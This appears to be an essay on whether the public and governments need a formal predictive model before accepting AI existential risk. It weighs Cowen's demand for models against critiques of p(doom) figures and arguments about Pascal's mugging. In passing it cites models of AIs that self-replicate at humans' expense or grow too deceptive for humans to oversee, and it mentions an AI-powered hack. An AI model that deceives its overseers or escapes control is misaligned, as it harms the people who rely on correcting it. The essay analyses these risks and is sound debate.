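# Does the public need a formal predictive model before it accepts an existential risk?

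## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast *EconTalk* that he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how artificial intelligence would end the world. As far as he could tell, none existed. He said that fears about COVID and climate change came with models that anyone could look at and that researchers tested against data. A forum post from that year, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, records his words.

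Cowen was addressing people who believe that AI systems more capable than humans could escape control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without a say in its future. For years few outsiders listened to them. By the autumn of 2026, the journalist Tim Harford could call their habit of quoting a "probability of doom" "suddenly mainstream" (*The problem with P(doom)*, 2026), although they still had no validated model to support the numbers. The question is whether the public and governments wait for a formal predictive model before they take a threat to humanity's survival seriously, and whether they should. Older dangers such as climate change, ozone loss, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids are as relevant as AI, because for each there is some record of who calculated what and when other people began to care.

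### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Existential risks* (2002) for dangers that are both global and terminal. His best-known definition covers any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Torres (2015) quotes and criticises this definition in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*.

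Philosophers still disagree about the details of the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, for example, whether the loss should be one of expected value or one of potential. The boundary between existential catastrophes and lesser disasters matters more for interpreting history and opinion polls. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which forecasters gave AI a 2.1 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, and a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction. Confusing the two can therefore change an estimate by a factor of more than five. COVID-19 and the thinning of the ozone layer also fell short of the definition, so they can inform us about existential risk only by analogy.

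Economists usually keep the word "risk" for dangers whose probabilities can be quantified. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that insurers struggle to cover AI because the evidence is thin and nobody knows how to price the threat. The term "existential risk" doesn't imply that the probability can be quantified, and whether anyone can put a sound number on the danger is part of the dispute.

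### What counts as a model

A formal predictive model is an explicit set of equations or rules that turns stated assumptions into a forecast others can inspect and rerun. Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one, with hidden assumptions that nobody has tested for consistency. Once the modeller writes the model down, other people can change an assumption and see what follows.

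The classic epidemic equations of William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick are an example of a formal predictive model. S is the share of people still susceptible to infection, and I is the share now infected. Each day a share βSI of the population catches the disease and a share γI recovers, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and γ how fast people recover. The outbreak grows as long as βS is larger than γ. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, it grows until only a third of people remain susceptible. If β were halved, for example by closing schools, growth would stop while two-thirds were still susceptible. A critic who thinks 0.3 is too high can substitute another figure and get a different forecast.

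Cowen's remarks on the podcast contain two standards. The weaker is that a model exists. He said that nobody had to like the climate and COVID models, only that there was "something you look at". The stricter is that researchers test the model against data, as he said they then did with those models. A validated model is a formal predictive model whose outputs someone has checked against observations it was not fitted to. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction this way, because no one would survive to compare it with the outcome, but researchers can check parts of the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen, and separately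 estimate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the method works only because the system is purely physical. Harford describes a project that tries something similar for AI by forecasting losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can compare with events.

Several other things are mistaken for models in public argument, and the trend line is the closest to one. Someone plots a century of global temperatures, fits a line and extends it to 2050. That line is also an equation, and anyone can rerun it, but its only assumption is that whatever drove past temperatures will continue. A climate model starts from the physics of heat and gases, so researchers can use it to work out what happens if emissions fall. A rising curve of AI test scores is a trend line, and getting from it to extinction requires further argument.

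An expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting probability judgements from experts or forecasters. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events, and they were rewarded for persuading one another. After months of this, the median AI expert still put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' median. Narayanan and Kapoor found from the participants' written rationales that they were not using quantitative models, so another team could repeat the procedure but could not rerun the reasoning behind the estimates.

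A bare probability is a number that a person states as their belief, with no model behind it that others can inspect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tweeted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". People in the field call such a number p(doom). It describes the speaker's state of mind. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, the only formal requirement is that it be consistent with the speaker's other probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" while adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

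A single number also does not show how much the speaker does not know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, of which one has a star and two are blank. Based on those faces alone, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But only one face in six is known to have a star, and as many as four in six could have one. All three figures rest on the same knowledge. Similarly, a p(doom) of 25 per cent might come from someone with plenty of evidence on both sides, or from someone with very little evidence who thinks it points three to one against disaster. Lohn argues that a policymaker should treat those two people differently, but cannot if they report only "25 per cent".

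Finally, a scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, which its writers present as plausible, not as calculated. Forecasters in the tournament came up with several, including one in which an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold and accidentally kills everyone. Scenarios serve a different purpose from models. Harford retells a case from the strategist Kees van der Heijden, who met planners at a mainframe computer company. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, and may well have been right, but they had not thought through whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know.

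### What counts as acceptance

People who say that the public "accepts" a risk can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

| Step | Meaning | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Thinking the risk is real | Answers to "could this happen?" |
| Concern | Being worried about it | Answers to "how worried are you?" |
| Priority | Ranking it high among other problems | Lists of the most important issues; votes |
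| Policy support | Backing a particular measure | Answers about a named law, tax or ban |
| Government action | Officials doing something about it | Statutes, budgets, treaties |

In the strict sense, acceptance is belief, the top row, and it need not lead to anything in the rows below. Plenty of people believe that an asteroid could end civilisation but don't worry about it. Cowen gives a clearer example in a newspaper column, *Sam Altman's exit* (2023). He writes that when he asks AI pessimists whether they have changed their investments to match their beliefs, they almost always say no.

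The priority people give a risk depends on what else is going on. Political scientists use the term salience for how high an issue ranks among the things people think about and vote on. Harford complains that AI has distracted people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but someone who has stopped thinking about nuclear war may believe in the danger as firmly as before. Government action can also vary independently of the other rows. Officials sometimes act on expert advice when few voters are paying attention, so a new law is poor evidence that the public was worried.

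"Accepting a risk" can also mean being willing to bear it, which is what regulators mean when they call a risk acceptable. One person might believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending the world and still want to go ahead for the sake of the medicine it could bring, while another might put the chance at one in ten thousand and find it intolerable. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that differing appetites for risk probably explain part of the quarrel over AI, and that those who carry most of the risk are not the ones deciding. People on both sides might learn from a model how large the danger is, but they could not learn from it how much danger to tolerate or on whose behalf.

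### Three claims

Three different claims hide in the demand for a model:

- the descriptive claim: people do not believe in an existential risk without a formal predictive model;
- the political claim: governments do not act on one without such a model;
- the normative claim: neither should.

Cowen's own words support the normative claim most directly, because they are about what people ought to do. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), which he posted on the blog Marginal Revolution a month before the podcast, discusses Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had given a probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen asked how "secure, robust, and validated" a model had to be before Hendrycks felt justified in announcing such a figure. In the November column he objected to stopping a major technology "on the basis of very little confirmed research". In late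 2025, on his podcast Conversations with Tyler (2025), he asked for peer review and a literature, and said that the burden of proof lay with the worriers.

Cowen also hints at the descriptive claim. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he passed on to his readers a summary of the *EconTalk* episode, according to which the worriers "need to make a more convincing case". On the show, he described their complaint that nobody had listened for twenty years and responded by inviting them to join "the discourse of science". This most naturally means that economists and scientists would listen to a model. To claim that the public cannot be moved without one would go much further, and Cowen would have trouble defending that claim, since he complained in the same interview that the worriers' long online essays "raise the level of anxiety".

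Narayanan and Kapoor also make the normative claim, and they apply it to the state. They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number without a method behind it is not an explanation. Yet they republished their essay in October 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they saw talk of p(doom) driving public debate and policy attention as never before. They are worried because, in their view, bare probabilities do influence people.

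We can test the descriptive and political claims against the historical record, but it cannot settle the normative one, because even if every government in history had acted on a hunch, they might all have been wrong to do so. The record can still inform the normative claim by giving some idea of how much harm waiting has done and how often people have raised false alarms.

### How to test them

A model is necessary for acceptance if the public never accepts a risk without one, so one clear case of acceptance before any model existed is enough to refute necessity. A model is sufficient if a good one always brings acceptance, so one good model that did not bring acceptance refutes sufficiency. Models may still help even if they are neither necessary nor sufficient. Single cases cannot show how much they help; that requires comparing people who have seen a model with similar people who have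 not.

Each step of acceptance needs its own test, since a treaty might require a model even if public concern does not. The definitions must also stay fixed. Counting Epstein's implicit models would make the necessity claim true by definition, because every belief about the future has such a model behind it. If only a fully validated model counts, any government that acted on an existential risk is a counterexample, since no such risk has ever had one. A defender of the claim has one fair reply to cases like ozone, which is that people may demand more proof of an unprecedented danger than of a familiar kind of harm.

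For each historical case, we need to know when the first model appeared, when concern rose, when policy followed, and what else happened at the time. The model's date is when experts first had it, because the public can take its conclusions on trust without seeing an equation. If concern came before the model and the model came before the treaty, the case contradicts the descriptive claim about concern but is consistent with the political claim. If the model came before both the concern and the treaty, the case is consistent with both claims, but the order of events does not show that the model caused either.

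Two rival causes of public acceptance recur. One is the focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws public and official attention to a problem. The other is the elite cue, a signal from politicians, experts or other prominent people that tells the public what to think. The two often occur together. Insiders had voiced fears like Hubinger's for years, and Harford suggests that Hubinger's tweet may have drawn a strong reaction because it followed an AI-powered hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If so, the public encountered an alarming incident, a worried insider and a bare probability at about the same time, and we can't determine from the dates alone which of them persuaded people.

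## The case that a model should come first

Cowen's complaints about p(doom) resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he argues from different premises and wants different things done.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen argues that fears about climate change and COVID came with models that anyone could inspect, and that science advances when people state their assumptions in a form that others can test. In his view, long essays pile up arguments without doing this, and leave readers more anxious but no closer to agreement. He concludes that people who fear AI should build models and send them to journals.

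He argued the last step most fully on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in 2023, a month before the podcast. He had asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that used a formal model to show that the risk is high. It returned a report on malicious uses of AI and a book by Bostrom, but neither met that description. He had also asked "people who ought to know", and one replied "zero". He suggested that anyone rejected by a top journal could post the paper online with the referees' reports and try a lesser journal. He wrote that a published model would make the idea more credible to scientists and to him.

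Cowen also drew two inferences from the gap, though he said neither showed the fears were wrong. One was that if the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent, or even 30, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. This does not follow in general, since clothes will almost certainly look different in twenty years and nobody can model how. But we are confident about fashion because it has always changed. People who expect extinction have no such record to rely on, so it is fair to ask them for a mechanism instead.

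The other inference was that a newcomer should learn something from the absence of papers. How much depends on how much likelier the papers would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that someone would have published a good model by now if the danger is real, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. A newcomer who initially put the chance of danger at 30 per cent should then lower it to about 22 per cent. If few economists had tried, or journals disliked the subject, the two chances of publication would be closer together and the drop smaller.

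Cowen's reply to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) shows most clearly what he wanted in a model. On Marginal Revolution, he called for two assumptions that he thought the paper neglected. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so for a while AIs will evolve to please. The second was that people can control AIs through principal-agent contracts, which economists recommend when an employer cannot watch how hard someone works. A shop owner, for instance, can charge the manager a fixed rent and let the manager keep the rest of the takings. The manager then keeps every extra pound that hard work brings in, and so has reason to work as hard as the owner would like. A manager who dislikes risk will want a steadier wage, which weakens the incentive, but will usually still do some work. Cowen thought similar bargains might hold with AIs,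 at least early on.

A toy calculation shows what equations would add here. Suppose obedient and self-promoting AIs start equally common. If customers' preferences increase the number of obedient AIs by 10 per cent a year, and self-promotion increases the number of self-promoting ones by 5 per cent, obedient AIs gradually become the large majority. If the two figures are swapped, their share of the total shrinks instead. The calculation can't settle which figures are right, but it shows that Cowen and Hendrycks disagree about two growth rates, not about whether evolution applies to AI.

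Six months later Cowen got a formal model, in a draft of *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). The paper describes an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI to help make and promote more AI. Unless the machines are perfectly transparent, those that divert production towards making more machines upset any efficient arrangement, and consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable outcome of competition. In a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2023), Cowen welcomed the draft with the words "we finally have a model of some of these claims", then went through its assumptions. In the model, output grows in step with inputs, but if costs rise with scale, self-copying machines would have more difficulty multiplying. Humans' only response to a bad machine is to destroy it if they catch it, whereas a richer model would let them offer it a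 contract. He added that machines might multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people.

This is the discussion Cowen had asked for, because each objection identifies an assumption that someone could change to see the effect. He did not say whether the model had changed his view of the danger. Equations alone would not have satisfied him. In the forum thread *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, one reader described a simple model in which AIs become better aligned with human aims until they are too good at deception for humans to oversee. The reader had sent it to Cowen, and reported that both of them thought it "cool, but not actual evidence".

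Another reader in that thread objected that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows where the technology is heading or what such an AI would want. This is a good objection to a forecast, but a weaker one to a model built to expose assumptions, which can be useful even if nobody believes its output.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, objected on different grounds in a comment that Cowen reposted. Ngo agreed that the field should have written more formal papers, but did not expect a formal model to clarify much. He thought it was enough to show that AI seeking power against human wishes is a credible hypothesis, because anyone who found it credible would want it investigated, whether they put the odds at 10 per cent or 90. That argument supports funding research, which is cheap, but it does not settle whether to halt a technology,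 because odds of one in ten and one in ten thousand could call for opposite decisions.

Evolutionary biology, which Cowen recommended to Hendrycks as a field full of models, shows that his premise about how science advances is only partly right. Charles Darwin set out natural selection in 1859 without equations, in a verbal argument backed by a great deal of evidence. Within a couple of decades it had persuaded most biologists that species evolve. But many of them doubted that natural selection was the main cause until Ronald Fisher, J.B.S. Haldane and Sewall Wright put the theory into mathematical form around 1930.

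### Whether Cowen has changed his view

Cowen still held this view in June 2025, after a blogger found faults in the forecasting model behind the AI 2027 scenario. He wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* that the episode vindicated his call for peer review and formal modelling. The episode supports the call for modelling better than the call for peer review, because the blogger could find the faults only once the forecasters had published their model. No journal was involved, though a referee might have caught the faults before the forecast spread.

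Cowen does not always hold himself to the same standard. In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (March 2026), he argued that customers buy the next version of a model if the last one pleased them, so AIs come under pressure to be useful and also to flatter. Armies will want AIs that can kill, but they prize obedience, so he thought the danger there comes from bad or mistaken humans. He concluded that the selection pressures are "relatively benign" apart from military use. The nature of these pressures is the first of the assumptions he had asked Hendrycks to model, and Cowen did not model it either. "Relatively benign" is also a prediction, and readers can check it no better than they could check Hendrycks's, though Cowen could reply that the burden of proof lies with those who predict disaster.

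By September 2026 Cowen was pressing a different test, which he had hinted at in 2023. Hindustan Times reported that he wanted the alarmists to back their views with trades, because he thought signs of doom should move markets well before the disaster. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the people he knew who worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that it might then kill everyone. Traders can profit only from the first belief, which optimists share, so a successful trade would be little evidence about extinction. A market price is not a model in any case, since it blends the beliefs of many traders and nobody can inspect the assumptions behind them.

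Cowen does accept that AI may advance quickly. According to Ryan Bourne in a Cato Institute discussion, Cowen was among hundreds of people who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could displace many workers. The statement was about the economy, not extinction.

### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start with a forecaster who announces an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask the forecaster to justify that number. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify such a forecast, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

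One way to estimate the probability of a new event is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for cars the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. The choice is harder for political events. When forecasters asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such cases may hold general lessons. But the main unknowns are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans and whether humans would lose control of it, and none of these cases is relevant to either question.

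Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, because impacts become rarer in a regular pattern as their energy increases. If they become eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy, then a thousandfold increase, which is three such steps, makes them about 500 times rarer. Data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics give the energy that would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The frequency of impacts at that energy gives the risk. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and no comparable law connects them. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation,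 and it has no bearing on loss of control.

That leaves subjective judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate can still cite a good track record as a reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting events quite unlike elections.

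They also argue that a forecaster could badly overstate rare dangers and still have an excellent record. Their example compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

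Those enormous figures depend on the mix of questions. A contest could consist entirely of rare events, with 1,000 questions that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true. About one would come true, but the cautious forecaster would expect ten. A few such contests would expose the bias. They would not show that someone who forecasts rare floods or bank failures well can also judge extinction, so the objection about elections is the better objection to track records.

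### The duty to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the legitimacy of government that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to private guesses or to companies using forecasts. But if officials base a restriction on a probability, they must be able to explain that probability to the people it burdens, and they can only get the explanation from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no such explanation. One of their examples is a limit on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and alter. Companies and users would lose something now, some far more than others, because of a danger that nobody can show to be likely.

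However, a duty to explain does not obviously include a duty to calculate, because officials can give reasons in words. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to prefer words to invented numbers. They call the Center for AI Safety's short statement on extinction risk, which contained no probability, "admirably blunt", although they disagree with it. Their conclusion depends on the stricter part of the principle, that reasonable people must be unable to reject the belief. That part would forbid a great deal of existing policy, because governments act on many beliefs about drugs and foreign affairs that reasonable people reject.

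If AI developers may be endangering everyone, a state that lets them continue is allowing some people to impose a risk on others who never agreed to it, and it seems to owe those people an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Yet governments make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that drug companies have an accepted way to show this, the clinical trial. If no sound method can show that the risk of extinction is high, none can show that it is low, and a demand for proof of safety would amount to a ban. People who think the danger is serious may accept a ban. Both sides agree that they lack a better forecast, so they are left disagreeing about who should bear the consequences of not knowing how large the risk is.

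### Where the two positions part

Cowen thinks a model would help and blames people worried about the risk for not producing one. Narayanan and Kapoor think a useful one isn't feasible. Even a credible model might be wrong, they point out, and since no model can calculate the chance of that, the final figure would still be partly a guess. In the preface to the 2026 reissue of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they limit the claim to existential risk from AI. Narayanan advises a panel that collects experts' forecasts about AI, and he considers the panel extremely valuable. He and Kapoor want policymakers to know that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike nearly all the other figures policymakers see, do not come from "a validated model or method", though they do not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead.

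Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also scorns p(doom) but is closer to Cowen on the remedy. Written after years of disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe, it advises readers to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports a related complaint from Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. To model an engineered plague, for example, they would need to consult a biologist.

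Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against hacking would presumably qualify, but restrictions on AI development would not, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such restrictions to make matters worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule can reject a restriction that is well worth having. Suppose that a restriction would halve the risk of a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as the restriction itself. It is worth having if the risk is above 0.02 per cent. At the tournament experts' median of 3 per cent, the expected benefit is 150 times the harm, while at one in a million the restriction does more harm than good. A government that adopts only policies that are worthwhile at every level of risk would reject it, which would be a terrible mistake if the experts were right. Narayanan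 and Kapoor would answer that "halve" is as much a guess as the 3 per cent. But as a reader who commented on the essay saw, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They promised to argue separately that restrictions would do so, because the unreliability of the estimates does not establish it.

### War plans and epidemics

Governments already prepare for some disasters without the kind of model Cowen asks for. The United States spends heavily to deter or fight a war over Taiwan, though it has no validated model of how likely that war is. Engineers can calculate a missile's range and planners can simulate a landing, but forecasts of whether China's leaders will order one rely on intelligence analysts, war games and expert judgement. If those methods are good enough to justify preparing for a war, it seems arbitrary to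 insist on a formal model for AI risk.

Cowen has a good reply to the Taiwan comparison. Nobody disputes how a war over Taiwan would come about, since China claims the island, armies have invaded across water before, and analysts can count the ships in satellite images. People do dispute how AI would end the world, and on the podcast Cowen asked for a model of that process as well as its probability. The Taiwan case therefore refutes the demand for a validated probability but not the demand for a worked-out mechanism.

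Military spending is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Much of it would fail the test of being helpful even if the risk is negligible, because missiles bought for a war that was never going to happen are wasted money. They could reply that wars at least have a rough reference class, and that voters have long accepted defence as a reason for taxes.

The COVID models that Cowen cited as an example relied partly on judgement. The transmission rate in their equations, β, depends on how easily the virus passes between two people who meet and on how many people each person meets. Researchers can measure the first fairly well, but the second changes as people react to news of the epidemic. If frightened people halve their contacts before any government tells them to, β halves too, and the equations don't predict whether they will. Someone modelling AI might likewise use equations for the growth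 of computing power and rely on judgement for how companies and governments would react.

This comparison leaves out that COVID modellers could see from case counts, within weeks, where they had guessed wrong about behaviour. People modelling extinction could check only the intermediate steps this way. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of that kind, on AI's test performance or its effects on jobs, because people can check them and learn whose forecasts to trust. But the wording of a question can make even these forecasts less useful. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

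## The case that arguments, incidents and trusted people are enough

Many people who worry about existential risk say Cowen has the burden of proof backwards, because a danger to everyone deserves attention well before anyone can model it. Others think the public and governments respond to threats they can picture or disasters they have seen, so even an excellent model would change little.

### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

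In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) takes from ordinary safety work the rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a danger but do as much harm as 8,000 deaths. If the disaster would kill 8 million people, the precaution is worth taking only when the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand, but if it would kill everyone, any chance above one in a million is enough. People who also count the generations who would never be born would take the precaution at an even lower probability.

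Price suggests the safety record of commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. He does not say what corresponds to a flight, which could be the release of one AI system or a year of AI development. If a flight corresponds to a year, the limit is about one in 100,000 over a century. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 is several hundred times higher.

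This rule is for deciding what to take seriously, and it isn't enough to justify a ban. A ban would also have to remove the danger, and if AI would speed up medicine, a ban could easily lead to more than 8,000 deaths.

The rule also needs a probability, and Price is content to take it from experts. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. Nobody had run large statistical trials. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed afterwards by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100 launches. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was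 about right.

Those engineers knew the seals from working on them, whereas people who fear AI are judging machines that nobody has built yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, still thinks the public should believe insiders. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, he points out that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had signed a letter about the danger. He rejects the theory that they are hyping their employers' shares. Sam Altman was warning of extinction before his company, OpenAI, existed, and Alan Turing expected machines to take control in 1951, when there were no technology companies.

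That is a fair answer to the charge of hype, but sincere people can share the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. A thousand signatures from such a group are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Price could reply that the threshold is low enough for the risk to meet it even if we give these opinions little weight. Suppose you think there is a one in a hundred chance that the tournament experts' 3 per cent is sound, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Your estimate is then 0.03 per cent, or 2.4 million expected deaths.

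### Whether the rule proves too much

If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, named this problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In his example, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If the stranger says a quadrillion people and you put the odds at only one in a trillion, the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths.

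Lowering the odds further doesn't help, because the stranger can always name a bigger number. Yudkowsky was thinking of methods that give a hypothesis a lower probability when it takes a longer computer program to express. But a short program can produce an enormous number. In the notation he borrowed, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow makes the description only one symbol longer, but the number becomes a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

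In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen compares prominent predictions of AI doom to a Pascal's mugging. In his version, somebody claims to be an alien, and the sensible response is to ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion.

Price answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the people giving the warnings think the probability is far from tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and defends acting on risks as small as one in a million. Its example is jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can still land on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for a failure that most of them will never see, yet nobody considers these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* is a little more cautious,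 arguing that people can reason fairly well about a one in 10,000 chance but only confuse themselves about one in a billion.

However, a high probability of disaster isn't enough to escape the problem, because what matters is how much an action would reduce the danger. Suppose that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that the stranger can help is tiny. A treaty that cut a 3 per cent risk by a tenth would easily make enough difference to be worthwhile, but one person's donation might not.

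A reader of the post about jet engines suggested that the basis of a probability matters more than its size. If astronomers calculate from thousands of observations that a new telescope has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, we can use that figure. If someone makes up a figure of one in a thousand, the truth could be many orders of magnitude lower. This is a good way to dismiss the mugger, but it concedes a lot to Cowen, because the astronomers' figure is trustworthy thanks to a model. The post's writer preferred to lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then act on the result.

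The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to people who give a grand claim a 1 per cent chance without new evidence and then argue from the size of the stakes. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low for perhaps a million years. If that is true, surviving this century is enormously valuable. Thorstad replies with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. People can invent such futures endlessly, and most must have very low probabilities because they can't all come true. The probabilities also multiply when a danger depends on several such guesses. A danger that would kill 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths if it depends on one claim with a 1 per cent chance, but 80 if it depends on four independent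 claims of that kind.

Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He had used 1 per cent only to illustrate that calling the case for a hypothesis "inconclusive" does not show that its probability is negligible. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), he complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk often leave unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. Chappell is right about the logic, but Thorstad is right that somebody still has to argue for the 1 per cent, because setting a low bar does not show that the risk meets it.

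A low standard of evidence can admit very speculative claims, as an example from physics shows. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) criticises scientists at the CERN particle laboratory for arguing that an experiment was safe enough if its risk was at worst comparable to natural extinction risks. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would still mean 8,000 expected deaths. But the paper also favours research on a much more speculative hypothesis, involving possible new physics associated with consciousness. It argues that even someone a thousand times less confident in the hypothesis than the author should support the research, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to scale down the stakes.

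### Ignorance is not safety

Governments ignore alien invasion because nobody has seen any aliens. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody could model what would happen next or consult past cases, but we would hardly conclude that we were safe. In his example, the sighting is reason enough to worry, even without a model. People who fear AI think they have the equivalent of a sighting, since several companies are openly trying to build machines more capable than humans.

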